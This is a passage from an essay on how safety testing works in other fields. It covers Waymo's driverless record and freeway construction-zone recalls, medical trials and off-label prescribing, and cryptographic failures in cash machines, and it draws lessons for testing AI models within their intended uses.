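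The 275 million miles would show only that the cars are no worse than human drivers. Proving a modest improvement takes far more driving, because deaths are so rare that chance has a large effect on the count. If driverless cars were 20 per cent safer, one would expect about 43 deaths over 5 billion miles, compared with 54 for human drivers. A count that averages 43 often varies by six or seven in either direction, so only about half of fleets this safe would have few enough deaths to rule out the human rate with 95 per cent confidence. The cars would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of ruling it out.

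Detecting a 5 per cent improvement takes 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years of driving for 100 cars. The difference between the two death rates is a quarter as large as with a 20 per cent improvement, and random error shrinks with the square root of the distance, so detecting it takes at least sixteen times as many miles.

Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, and Kalra and Paddock's figures for them are correspondingly lower:

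| What the test must show, with 95 per cent confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than that of human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The true rate to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20 per cent better than that of human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

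These calculations treat all the miles as if one unchanging driver had driven them, but companies keep revising their software. Waymo pools the miles from all its software and hardware releases because splitting them up would leave too few in each group. It notes that researchers who study automatic braking also pool data from different manufacturers' systems. Pooling is a reasonable way to measure what the cars have done so far, but it provides much weaker evidence about the newest release. Suppose a new release doubled the rate of injury crashes from 0.67 to 1.34 per million miles, and had driven 5 million of the 271 million miles. The pooled rate would rise only to 0.68. Waymo therefore also checks each release against safety criteria before using it on the road.

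### Limiting where the car may drive

Kalra and Paddock's figures are for cars that can drive wherever a person can, which would be Level 5 on the industry's scale of automation. No such cars exist yet, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. Waymo's cars are Level 4, which means they do all the driving without supervision, but only under certain conditions.

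Engineers call a driverless system's approved driving conditions its *operational design domain*. These are the roads, speeds, weather and places in which the system may drive itself. For example, a domain might cover the city streets of Phoenix at up to 45 miles an hour, in any weather except floods.

A smaller domain lets a company match its test miles more closely to the miles it will drive with passengers. Such a match was one of Kaur's conditions for inferring safety from test results, and the hardest one for the developer of a general-purpose model to meet. A smaller domain does not in itself reduce the number of test miles needed, because that number depends on the death rate the test has to rule out. If the permitted streets have fewer deaths per mile than the country as a whole, the number goes up.

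No company can drive hundreds of millions of miles in each new area before opening it, so companies look for other evidence. In scenario tests, they set up a situation, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van, and see what the car does. In simulation, they can repeat the situation thousands of times with small changes, and include crashes too dangerous to stage.

Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about the mistakes that kill people now, but not about mistakes that only a computer would make, because crashes between human drivers include none of them.

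Waymo expands its service in stages. In a new city, it first drives with a specialist behind the wheel, then with no one at the wheel and only employees as passengers, and finally with the public. Freeways come later. When Waymo opened its Dallas service to everyone in August 2026, it had yet to begin driverless tests on the city's freeways. It described those tests as the last step before offering freeway rides.

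A company can also narrow the conditions in which its cars may drive. During an April 2026 recall over flooded roads, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its cars and changed their maps while it worked on a permanent fix, according to a letter from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator of vehicle safety. Kalra and Paddock had recommended that regulators take a similar approach by allowing pilot studies and revising the rules as results came in. They did not expect any method to establish before release whether the cars were safe.

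### Waymo's record on city streets

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, regardless of fault, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. That rate is 82 per cent lower, which amounts to 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

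The comparison group is people driving passenger vehicles in the same counties, on the same types of road. Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes. It also raises the human figure to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. This correction favours Waymo only slightly, since the reduction would still be about 74 per cent without it. The results vary by city, from 65 per cent in Los Angeles to 90 per cent in San Francisco.

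Waymo produced this analysis and has an interest in the result, but it took the crash counts from reports that federal rules require, published the data and used methods from peer-reviewed papers. IIHS made its own comparison for 2021 to 2024, covering about 50 million driverless miles, and found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. It had to rely on Waymo for the mileage, which companies do not have to disclose. The IIHS president said that current data collection was not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

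The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on city streets is therefore strong. It is much weaker for deaths, which Waymo does not report separately because it has not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. Even if no one had died, Waymo's 271.3 million miles would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. The comparison also leaves out freeways, because Waymo had driven too few miles on them.

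### The freeway closures

Waymo's cars drove into closed sections of freeway at least 13 times in the spring of 2026. The Washington Times (2026) reports six incidents around Phoenix in April and seven cars that drove between lane-closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. Waymo stopped its freeway rides and recalled 3,871 vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company says the software might fail to recognise the construction zone or might give too much priority to avoiding some other hazard.

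Waymo began installing new software on 16 June. It resumed freeway driving on 25 June, according to a copy of the federal recall record, *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones*. Holt (2026) did not report the return until 29 July, in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

The new software did not solve the problem. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo's later recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Early in November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. On Interstate 280, another car tried to overtake highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

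On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. A spokesman told KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working. Waymo, which called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", then paused freeway rides across the country, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the company continued to carry passengers on city streets and to test on freeways with specialists at the wheel.

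Waymo filed a new recall on 19 November and said the closed-lane incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. As of 30 November, Waymo had no final remedy and was still keeping its driverless service off freeways. Before lifting the ban, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. It has set no date for a decision.

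### Whether the tests had a gap

The closures happened inside the approved domain, since Waymo had permission to drive on California's freeways and roadworks are normal on freeways. A domain defined as a list of roads can therefore include situations that the tests covered badly. A map looks the same after a lane closes, so the car has to detect the closure itself.

The spring incidents may well have come from a gap in coverage. Cars that failed to recognise a construction zone may have had too little practice with that kind of zone. The other fault Waymo described occurs only when a closure and a second hazard are present together, and combinatorial testing is meant to catch faults of that kind.

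A gap in coverage is a less convincing explanation for what happened in the autumn. By then Waymo knew about the problem, had changed the software and had decided that the cars were fit to return, but it lacked good enough evidence that the change worked. NHTSA is investigating a similar case, in which Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses. Most of the violations came after a software update meant to prevent them, according to Claims Journal.

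None of the Waymo cars that entered closed lanes hit anything, so counting injury crashes over more miles would not have exposed the problem. The DMV instead counted how often cars entered places where people were working, and acted before anyone was hurt. Highway crews and police officers would have been useful advisers because they know how closures differ from one night to the next. Some delegation to specialists may therefore be worthwhile even when the developer runs the tests and the domain is narrow.

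### Keeping an AI model inside tested uses

California could enforce its order because a freeway is easy to identify. Each car's software has a map and can plan routes that avoid freeways. Waymo also owns all the cars, so it could withdraw them from freeways in five metropolitan areas without asking customers to do anything.

A general-purpose AI model has no defined set of uses comparable to a driverless car's approved driving conditions. The same question about a drug dose may come from a nurse, a worried parent or a student writing an essay. A developer can forbid medical use in its terms of service, but it then has to guess from the conversation who is asking and why, and users can lie. If the developer has released the model for anyone to download, it cannot withdraw the model from a use that turns out to be dangerous.

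An application is easier to restrict. A hospital can set up its note-taker to accept only recordings of consultations, in languages the hospital has tested, and to produce only a draft for a doctor to sign. A software company can give its coding agent a copy of the database and no access to the original. Ordinary software can enforce these limits. The homework helper is harder to restrict because a child can type anything into it. The school would need a filter to recognise conversations that have strayed from homework, and the filter would make mistakes.

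Kalra and Paddock make a similar distinction between cars and their parts. Engineers can define the temperatures and impacts that an air bag has to withstand and recreate them in a laboratory. Traffic is too varied and unpredictable to recreate this way, so developers also have to test cars on public roads. An open chatbot is more like the car in traffic, while a note-taker with fixed inputs is somewhat closer to the air bag. But even the note-taker will be used in consultations where two people speak at once, just as Waymo's cars came across closed lanes on roads where they were allowed to drive.

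Unlike a Waymo passenger, who cannot order the car onto a freeway that the company has ruled out, users of a general-purpose model can put it to a new use whenever they like. Doctors can similarly prescribe a drug for a disease that the regulator never approved it to treat.

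## Medicine: statistical theory, drug trials and off-label prescribing

Before a regulator approves a drug for a disease, the manufacturer has to show that it works for that disease, usually in a randomised trial. The statistical theory behind these trials came from agriculture. Doctors adopted it in the 1940s and made many mistakes in applying it over the following decades. They also prescribe drugs for diseases and kinds of patients that the trials didn't cover.

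### From wheat fields to hospital wards

The statistician Ronald Fisher developed the theory of randomisation in the 1920s at Rothamsted, an English agricultural research institute. Suppose an experimenter there has eight plots of wheat and wants to know whether a fertiliser raises the yield. Some plots have better soil than others, and nobody knows which. If the experimenter chooses four plots to fertilise, the choice may favour the better soil. Fisher's solution was to pick the plots at random, for example by drawing numbered cards.

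There are 70 ways to choose four plots out of eight. If the fertiliser does nothing, each plot will yield the same with or without it, and the cards determine only which four yields are recorded as "fertilised". The chance that these are the four highest yields is 1 in 70. The experimenter can calculate this without knowing anything about the soil, because the only randomness came from the cards. Matthews (2025), in *The problematic history of randomised controlled trials*, explains that randomisation deals with unknown differences in this way even in very small experiments.

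Doctors comparing treatments usually relied on alternation instead, giving the new treatment to every other patient and the old one to the rest. A doctor who knew which treatment came next could bias the comparison by holding one patient back and sending in another. In the early 1930s, the UK's Medical Research Council (MRC) ran a trial of a serum for pneumonia in which doctors put older patients in the untreated group to avoid wasting serum on them. The MRC asked Austin Bradford Hill, a statistician at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, to review the draft report. His review was so damning that the MRC's secretary would not release it even to the doctors who had run the trial.

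### The streptomycin trial

In the 1940s, American researchers found that a new antibiotic, streptomycin, was effective against tuberculosis in test tubes and guinea pigs. Britain was short of dollars after the war and could buy only a little of it. Crofton (2004), a doctor who helped run the trial that followed, describes it in *The MRC randomized trial of streptomycin and its legacy*. Patients often recovered from lung tuberculosis without drugs, so a few recoveries on streptomycin would have proved little. Hill argued that it would be unethical not to compare the drug with bed rest, the standard treatment.

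The trial took patients aged 15 to 30 with recent, rapidly advancing tuberculosis in both lungs. Fifty-five of them received streptomycin as well as bed rest, and 52 received bed rest alone. Hill used random numbers to order cards marked S or C, with separate series for men and women at each hospital. The cards went into numbered, sealed envelopes, and staff opened the next one only after they had accepted a patient. Three specialists graded the chest X-rays each month without knowing who had received the drug. The patients did not know that they were in a trial.

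Within six months, four of the 55 patients on streptomycin had died, compared with 15 of the 52 on bed rest by Crofton's count. The Clinical Times puts the second figure at 27 per cent, which would be 14 deaths. Fisher's reasoning about the wheat applies here too. If streptomycin made no difference, the same 19 patients would have died whichever card they drew. The chance that four or fewer of them would have drawn an S is about 1 in 300, or about 1 in 160 if there were 14 deaths on bed rest. (These figures ignore the separate series for each hospital and sex.)

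The advantage did not grow after that. Over the next six months, eight more patients died in the streptomycin group and nine more in the other. Crofton watched patients improve on the drug and then get worse as their bacteria became resistant to it, especially after the fourth month. Doctors soon learned to combine streptomycin with a second drug, which made resistance less common. A three-month trial with the same envelopes would have compared the treatments just as fairly, but it would probably have missed resistance, the main problem with the treatment.

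### The parts of the theory that Hill left out

Hill took little from Fisher except perhaps the random numbers. Matthews (2026), in the third part of the same history, quotes Hill telling a meeting in 1982 that Fisher was "too elaborate anyway for medicine". Hill wanted random numbers mainly because doctors could not predict the next treatment assignment and so could not steer particular patients towards it.

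Hill also taught statistics to several generations of doctors. His *Principles of Medical Statistics* grew out of 17 articles in *The Lancet* in 1937 and went through 12 editions in 54 years, according to *Woods and Russell, Hill, and the emergence of medical statistics*. Until the sixth edition, in 1955, it presented alternation as a form of random allocation. Hill later explained that he had left out the word "randomisation" to avoid scaring doctors off. Matthews (2026), in the second part of the history, doubts this because the book included other technical material, such as standard errors and correlation. Matthews thinks Hill never fully grasped Fisher's theory, and Hill admitted he found university lectures on statistics "mathematical and entirely over my head".

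One loss was the *factorial design*, which Fisher used to test several treatments in one experiment. With 400 patients and two drugs, researchers can give 100 patients neither drug, 100 the first, 100 the second and 100 both. They can then compare 200 patients on each drug with 200 who are not taking it, and also see whether the drugs interact. Two separate trials of the same size would need 800 patients and would not show whether the drugs interact. Yet fewer than 1 per cent of randomised trials use factorial designs, and Matthews partly blames Hill. Alternation also persisted. It and similar methods still accounted for nearly a quarter of trials in pregnancy and newborn care in the late 1970s.

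Chalmers (2010), in *Why the 1948 MRC trial of streptomycin used treatment allocation based on random numbers*, thinks statistical theory mattered much less. He sees the history of trials mainly as a history of making fair comparisons, which doctors were already attempting in the eighteenth century. In his view, the important step was concealing the treatment allocation, and the streptomycin report explained clearly how the researchers had done it.

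Hill's simplified method protected the trial from the fault that had spoiled the pneumonia study, and doctors were willing to adopt it. Chalmers is probably right that this mattered most in 1948. Matthews has good evidence that the simplification had drawbacks, but it is harder to show that doctors would have accepted the full theory. Donald Mainland, who had trained as a doctor, taught himself statistics from Fisher's book and corresponded with Fisher, did try to teach it to them. His 1952 textbook explained why alternation was not good enough, but it never became as influential as Hill's. Mainland, a medical graduate, understood the theory better than Hill, a professor of medical statistics, so profession was a poor guide here to who could apply it.

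Mainland also pointed out that the patients at a particular clinic are hardly ever a random sample of everyone with the disease. Random allocation makes the two groups in a trial comparable with each other, but it does not make them resemble patients elsewhere. The streptomycin trial was strong evidence about people aged 15 to 30 and much weaker evidence about people of 70.

### Statistical errors in medical journals

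In 1936 Mainland complained in the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) that much of the medical literature took too little account of chance and small samples. Gore, Jones and Rytter (1977) checked 13 consecutive issues of the same journal. Of the 62 papers that used statistical analysis, about half (32) contained at least one error, and 18 had fairly serious ones. Only five (8 per cent) had an error that led to a false claim in the summary, which is the part busy doctors are most likely to read.

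In a 1994 BMJ editorial, *The scandal of poor medical research*, the statistician Douglas Altman described studies with the wrong design, too few patients, unsuitable analyses and conclusions that did not follow. He put much of this down to doctors needing publications to get promoted, whether or not they had any training or interest in research. He asked for "less research, better research, and research done for the right reasons".

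Some statistical errors have survived in the best journals. Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers (2011) checked neuroscience papers in five leading journals, including *Science* and *Nature*, for the mistake of concluding that two effects differ because one is statistically significant and the other is not. For example, a drug may have a significant effect in men but not in women even though the two effects are almost the same size, with one just above the threshold for significance and the other just below it. To show that the drug works better in men, researchers have to test the difference itself. The mistake appeared in 79 of the 157 papers where it could have occurred.

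None of these surveys compared doctors with statisticians doing the same work, so they cannot show how many of the errors came from a lack of training. They do show that knowing the subject is not enough to prevent such errors, since the neuroscientists presumably knew their field well.

### Statisticians, guidelines and checklists

Medicine responded by bringing in more statisticians and making researchers commit to their analyses in advance. In 1998, drug regulators and manufacturers from Europe, Japan and the United States agreed on a guideline called ICH E9. Under this guideline, a qualified and experienced statistician should take responsibility for all the statistical work in a drug trial. Researchers also have to state the main outcome and the main analysis before they see the results, so that they can't try twenty analyses and report the one that came out well. A 2019 addendum added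 that they should define exactly which effect they are estimating, including how they will count patients who stop taking the drug.

Journals adopted reporting standards. The best known is CONSORT, a checklist first published in 1996. It lists what researchers should report about a trial, including how they produced the random sequence, how they concealed it and how many patients dropped out. These details make a bad trial easier to recognise, though reporting them does not improve the trial itself.

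Reporting has improved since then. Dechartres and colleagues (2017) examined assessments of 20,920 trials. Among those published between 1986 and 1990, 69 per cent did not make clear how the researchers had produced the random sequence, compared with 31 per cent in 2011 to 2014. For concealment, the figure fell from 70 to 45 per cent, so close to half of the later trials still left readers unsure about the precaution that Hill had thought most important. Other things also changed in those years, including the training of researchers, so the trend does not prove that CONSORT caused the improvement.

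The evidence on statisticians is better, though it is limited to one journal. Cobo and colleagues (2007) ran a randomised factorial trial at the Spanish journal *Medicina Clínica*. Some submitted papers got an additional reviewer with statistical training, and for some the editors suggested a reporting checklist to the reviewers. Adding a statistical reviewer improved the papers, but suggesting a checklist had no clear effect.

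After these reforms, doctors still chose the question, the patients and the outcomes that matter, but statisticians had a say in the design and analysis. Hospitals that test AI could divide the work the same way. Doctors know which mistakes in a note would hurt someone, but they may not know how little a few hundred clean recordings can prove, especially if they all come from one ward.

### Approval for a stated use

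A regulator approves a drug for the disease, doses and kinds of patients stated on its label, not as safe in general. The manufacturer runs and pays for the trials. It usually begins with toxicity tests in animals and small trials in people to find a tolerable dose, then moves to larger trials in patients with the disease. To sell the drug for a second disease, it needs new evidence that the drug works for that disease, though it can usually reuse much of the early safety work.

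Doctors may nevertheless prescribe an approved drug for something else, which is called *off-label* use. McGill University's *BEWARE* explains that Canada does not prohibit this and that doctors in every specialty do it. It may be more common among patients whom trials are less likely to include, such as people with rare diseases. A cancer drug approved for one type of tumour may also help against another. For some patients, an off-label drug is the only treatment available.

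Off-label prescribing delegates the decision to the doctor, who knows the patient and can weigh the alternatives, which the regulator could not do in advance. But nobody has to run a trial of the new use. In many places doctors don't have to record what they prescribed the drug for, which makes the results hard to study.

### Adverse events in Quebec

Some primary care clinics in Quebec used an electronic record system that, unusually, required doctors to enter the reason for each new prescription and for stopping any drug. These records made possible a large study, *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events in an Adult Population* (Eguale and colleagues, 2016), which covered 46,021 adults who received 151,305 new prescriptions between 2005 and 2009. The study followed each prescription until treatment ended or until the end of 2010.

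The researchers compared the recorded reasons with a database from Health Canada, the national regulator, to identify off-label uses. *Association Between Off-Label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events in Adults* (Syrop, 2015) describes how they then graded the scientific evidence that the drug worked for each off-label use. Off-label uses made up 17,847 of the prescriptions, or 11.8 per cent. *Adverse events more common with off-label drug use* (Boggs) reports that about four in five of these lacked strong evidence.

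An adverse event counted only if the doctor stopped the drug because of a side effect or an allergic reaction (2 Minute Medicine, *Off-label use of prescription drugs associated with adverse drug events*). There were 3,484 such events. In the table, a person-month is one patient taking a drug for one month. The last column adjusts for differences such as age, sex, other illnesses and the number of drugs a patient was taking.

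| Use of the drug | Adverse events per 10,000 person-months | Adjusted risk compared with approved use (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 12.5 | 1 |
| Off-label, all | 19.7 | 1.44 (1.30 to 1.60) |
| Off-label, strong evidence | 13.2 | 1.10 (0.88 to 1.38) |
| Off-label, no strong evidence | 21.7 | 1.54 (1.37 to 1.72) |

After adjustment, adverse events were 44 per cent more frequent in off-label use, and almost all of the excess came from uses without strong evidence. Eguale and colleagues describe the risk of off-label uses with strong evidence as the same as that of approved uses. That is a little too confident, because there were only about 3,400 such prescriptions, too few for a precise estimate, and the confidence interval runs from 12 per cent lower to 38 per cent higher.

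Only one of the two kinds of off-label use differs significantly in risk from approved use. This alone does not show that the two kinds differ from each other, and assuming that it does is the mistake Nieuwenhuis and colleagues looked for. A rough direct comparison, based on the published figures, suggests that off-label use without strong evidence carried about 1.4 times the risk of off-label use with it (95 per cent interval roughly 1.1 to 1.8). The difference is therefore unlikely to be chance alone, but it could be small.

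MDedge's *Off-label prescriptions frequently cause adverse events* gives examples from the study. Patients became agitated on amitriptyline for migraine, hallucinated on trazodone for insomnia and gained weight on olanzapine for depression. The class of drug affected the rate of adverse events more than whether the use was off-label. Drugs for infections had 66.2 events per 10,000 person-months, more than three times the rate for off-label use overall. Patients taking eight or more drugs had over five times the risk of those taking one or two.

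### What the records cannot show

Eguale and colleagues observed what doctors prescribed rather than assigning patients to approved or off-label treatment, an objection the dermatologist Steven Feldman raised in Boggs' report. Doctors tend to turn to off-label drugs when the usual ones have failed, so the off-label patients may have been sicker or more sensitive to drugs from the start. The researchers could adjust for age and other illnesses, but not for everything a doctor notices about a patient. Random allocation would have dealt with this problem, and a randomised trial of an off-label use is more or less what a regulator would want before approving that use.

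The definition of an adverse event creates another difficulty. Patients will often put up with a dry mouth or some dizziness if the drug is helping them, but the same side effect is a reason to stop if it isn't. Drugs without good evidence that they work may therefore have more recorded events even if they cause no more side effects. Recording may also vary between doctors. Patients with greater continuity of care had more recorded adverse events, possibly because a doctor who knows a patient well hears about more of them.

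Other studies disagree about the size of the problem, and some have the same weaknesses. *Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use* classified a quarter of prescription uses in the United States as off-label and linked them to worse health, but people in worse health also need unusual treatments more often. At an Italian children's hospital, *Safety of Off-Label Pharmacological Treatment in Pediatric Neuropsychiatric Disorders* found reactions to 13.0 per cent of off-label prescriptions and 13.4 per cent of approved ones. Children on two off-label drugs had much higher odds of a reaction than children on none, but they may also have been the hardest to treat.

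Feldman also thought the additional risk was too small to matter. Before adjustment, it was 7.2 events per 10,000 person-months, or about one more event for every 116 years of treatment. That is small for one patient but not for a health system whose doctors write millions of prescriptions. Chester Good, who co-wrote a commentary on the study, accepted that many off-label uses are in the patient's interest but opposed letting companies promote them. Good's view seems better. The study gives little reason to stop doctors from prescribing off-label but some reason to make them check the evidence first, and a company's sales staff are unlikely to help with that.

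### Patients whom the tests left out

A drug can also cause unexpected harm in its approved use if the trials left out some of the people who will take it. From 1977 to 1993, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) kept women who could become pregnant out of most early drug trials to protect unborn children. Companies use early trials to look for a suitable dose, so for sixteen years they tested doses mostly on men. Gaikwad recounts that when the FDA changed its policy in 1993, it acknowledged that the old approach had in effect fitted drugs to middle-aged white men. Women could take part in later trials, so doctors still had some evidence about them, but the rule reduced the evidence on the doses women needed.

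A more recent case is the pulse oximeter, a clip that shines light through a fingertip to estimate how much oxygen the blood is carrying. Manufacturers calibrated it mostly on people with light skin, and darker skin absorbs more of the light. Sjoding and colleagues (2020) compared oximeter readings with blood samples taken from the same hospital patients within minutes. An oximeter reading of 92 to 96 per cent would suggest to a doctor that a patient was getting enough oxygen. When the oximeter gave a reading in that range, the true figure was below 88 per cent in 11.7 per cent of measurements in Black patients, compared with 3.6 per cent in white patients.

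Other researchers had reported the effect in 2005, but the devices stayed in use without a fix. At the time of Sjoding's study, the FDA's guidance asked manufacturers to test an oximeter on at least ten people, including at least two with dark skin, or 15 per cent of the group if that was more. The average accuracy across such a group can look good even if the readings are poor for the people with dark skin. In January 2025, the FDA proposed larger tests with a wider range of skin tones.

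Doctors were using the oximeters as the makers intended, so a rule against unapproved uses would have made no difference. Having specialists in charge did not help much either. Hospital doctors used oximeters on Black patients every day, but each saw only a few cases in which a blood sample contradicted the oximeter. The pattern became clear only after a comparison of thousands of paired measurements. A hospital could miss a fault in its AI note-taker in the same way, for example if the software made more mistakes with one group's accent.

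Regulators therefore keep watching drugs after approval. Weidinger and colleagues describe how reports to an American database helped reveal that Covid-19 vaccines could cause inflammation of the heart muscle. Males aged 12 to 17 were most at risk, and health authorities issued a warning and adjusted the dosage advice for them. But a reaction appears in such a database only if someone recognises and reports it. Registries and studies like the one in Quebec can find harms that individual doctors don't connect with the drug.

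### Whether AI should be tested like a drug

Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, argues that the AI industry has relied too heavily on general benchmarks. She points out that a drug is tested for a specific illness, dose and type of patient, rather than judged safe in general. She wants safety researchers to design evaluations for all the ways people use AI.

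The comparison supports her on the main point. Nobody can usefully say whether a drug is safe without knowing the patient and the dose, and a model's safety depends on its use in the same way. The Quebec study also gives her some support, since the additional harm occurred mostly in uses that nobody had studied well. But nobody can test all the ways people use AI, and drugs are not tested for every use either. Manufacturers pay for trials of the few uses that look profitable, and doctors decide about the rest.

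Drug approval is also a weak argument for leaving the testing to hospitals and schools. The manufacturer tests each approved use under a regulator's rules, and doctors only decide whether to prescribe the drug for other uses. If AI companies followed this model strictly, they would have to run a trial of the note-taker in hospitals before selling it for use there. They would also have to do the equivalent of early toxicity testing, which is largely the same whatever disease the drug is for, and so resembles a general safety benchmark more than a test of one use.

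A drug stays the same for decades, so evidence about it accumulates, and old studies still apply to medicines from the 1980s that doctors prescribe today. An AI developer may replace its model within months, and a hospital using it then has to test again. Drugs also reach most patients through someone with a medical licence. Even with that safeguard, four in five off-label prescriptions in Quebec lacked strong evidence. People who ask a chatbot about their symptoms have no licensed professional choosing for them, and neither do programmers who pick an encryption method from a software library.

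The Quebec record system may be easier to copy than the approval process. Doctors there had to enter what each drug was for and why they stopped it, so researchers could measure the harm from uses that no manufacturer had tested. A hospital could similarly ask doctors who use an AI note-taker to record the type of consultation and every correction they make to the draft, and hospitals using the same model could pool the results.

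## Cryptography in cash machines and phone apps

Programmers who need encryption seldom invent their own. They take a method that cryptographers have analysed, often one with a mathematical proof of its security, and build it into a cash machine or a phone app. Like the doctors who took up statistics, many of them use theory they have not studied. Cryptographers' checks are about as rigorous as any safety testing, so failures that appear once a method is in use are good evidence of what such checks can miss.

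### What a proof of security says

An encryption scheme uses a secret key to turn a readable message into a scrambled one. *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) divides a proof of security into four parts. Cryptographers first describe the scheme exactly. They then define what the attacker wants, can see and can compute. Next, they state their assumptions, for example that nobody can quickly find the factors of a very large number. Finally, they prove that the attacker could succeed only if one of those assumptions were false.

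One standard definition of an attacker's success uses a guessing game. The attacker chooses two messages of equal length and gives them to someone who holds the key. That person secretly tosses a coin to decide which message to encrypt, then returns the encrypted message. The attacker may submit many more pairs, and the key holder uses the same toss to choose from each pair. A scheme is secure in this sense if no attacker can guess the toss noticeably better than chance.

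An attacker can win this game even against a strong cipher. Ciphers such as the widely used AES standard scramble data in fixed-size blocks. In *electronic codebook mode* (ECB), the software encrypts each block separately with the same key, so identical blocks stay identical after encryption. The attacker can submit one message of two identical blocks and another of two different ones. If the scrambled blocks match, the key holder encrypted the first message. The attacker wins every time without breaking the cipher. A real eavesdropper could use the same weakness to see which parts of a file repeat.

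A proof covers only the scheme it describes, which may differ from the one in use. In 2009 the cryptographer Yehuda Lindell proved the security of a method that two Bluetooth devices with screens, such as a phone and a laptop, use to agree on a key. Nine years later, Biham and Neumann broke the method. The devices exchange points on a curve, each with two coordinates, and check that nobody has altered them. Lindell assumed that the check covered both coordinates, but in real Bluetooth devices it covered only one. An attacker who set the unchecked coordinate to zero had a one-in-four chance of making both devices adopt a key that the attacker knew.

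Koblitz and Menezes would prefer to call such results "arguments", because people outside the field may take a proof to mean certainty. They still think proofs are useful. A proof rules out some kinds of attack, so testers can concentrate on the others and on the proof's assumptions.

### How banks protected PINs

*Why Cryptosystems Fail* (Anderson, 1993) surveyed fraud at cash machines when banks were the second-largest users of cryptography, after governments. Most machines used a version of an IBM system. The bank encrypted the customer's account number with a secret "PIN key", converted the result to decimal digits and took the first four, which are 0224 in Anderson's example. It then added an offset, 6565, digit by digit to get the customer's chosen PIN, 6789.

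Anyone who had the PIN key could forge a card for any account, so the banks took care to hide it. Two officials each carried half of another key to the cash machine and typed it in, and the central computer used the combined key to send the PIN key in encrypted form. Banks in the Visa and Mastercard networks were also supposed to buy *security modules*, essentially PCs in safes, which handled keys and PINs so that the banks' programmers never saw them unencrypted. The aim was that nobody could commit systematic fraud without the help of at least two members of staff.

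The designers expected criminals to have the skills of a government signals agency. Anderson traces this to the 1970s, when companies hired their cryptographers from government and adopted the military's emphasis on secrecy. The designers also assumed that banks would know how to build a secure system from the parts, or would hire competent consultants.

### How thieves took the money

The thieves Anderson found rarely needed any cryptography. A bank clerk in Hastings, England, issued an extra card for a customer's account and made 43 withdrawals of £200. The bank's posted statements omitted any item already shown on a cash machine statement, and the clerk used this to hide the thefts. The bank did not believe the customer when she complained, and it learned the truth only because the clerk confessed.

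In New York, a dismissed cash-machine technician watched customers type their PINs and picked up their discarded receipts, which showed the full account number. He copied the numbers onto blank cards and stole more than $80,000. Two men later used the same method in England. The bank that lost most to them did not stop printing full account numbers until mid-1992, after Anderson repeated the fraud on television.

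Another bank had kept its losses low by requiring two people to handle unissued cards and PINs. A manager abolished the rule to save money, and losses rose tenfold. Anderson does not give the amounts, but the comparison is useful because it covers the same bank before and after a single change.

Banks also weakened the PIN. One advised its customers to disguise their PIN as a four-letter word in a grid of otherwise random letters, and to keep the grid with the card. A thief could find only about two dozen words in such a grid, so three tries gave a 1 in 8 chance of guessing the PIN, up from 1 in 3,333.

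A large British bank wrote each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip, but did not include the account number in the encryption. Although the cipher worked correctly, a thief could replace the account number on his own card with someone else's and withdraw money from that account with his own PIN.

Anderson also listed weaknesses in how banks used encryption equipment, which were closer to what the industry had worried about. Only two of those weaknesses had led to losses, and both could equally count as implementation errors. He concluded that most fraud came from such errors and from bad management.

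Anderson's survey was not a random sample. He collected cases from customers he was advising in lawsuits against the banks, and from former bank staff, criminals and published reports. He did not add up losses by cause, and the survey might have missed a thief who had stolen a PIN key without being noticed. However, a senior scientist at the US National Security Agency, who had access to better information, told a workshop in 1993 that the vast majority of security failures came from implementation details.

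### Why the designers did not find out

When an aircraft crashes, several organisations investigate, and pilots and manufacturers read the findings. Designers of encryption equipment had no such reports, because governments classified their failures and British banks denied that their systems had failed. When customers complained of "phantom withdrawals", the banks told them that they were lying or mistaken, or that a relative had taken the money.

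Most disputed withdrawals happened near the customer's home. The banks treated this as evidence against the customer, arguing that a computer fault would produce disputed withdrawals all over the country. But it was also evidence of theft by bank staff, since a dishonest clerk at the local branch would withdraw money nearby too.

Nobody knew how often cash machines went wrong, because there were no central records of complaints. In June 1992 a British minister said errors affected at most two of the three million transactions made each day. During the lawsuit, the official estimate rose to 1 in 34,000. Anderson guessed 1 in 10,000, or 300 a day.

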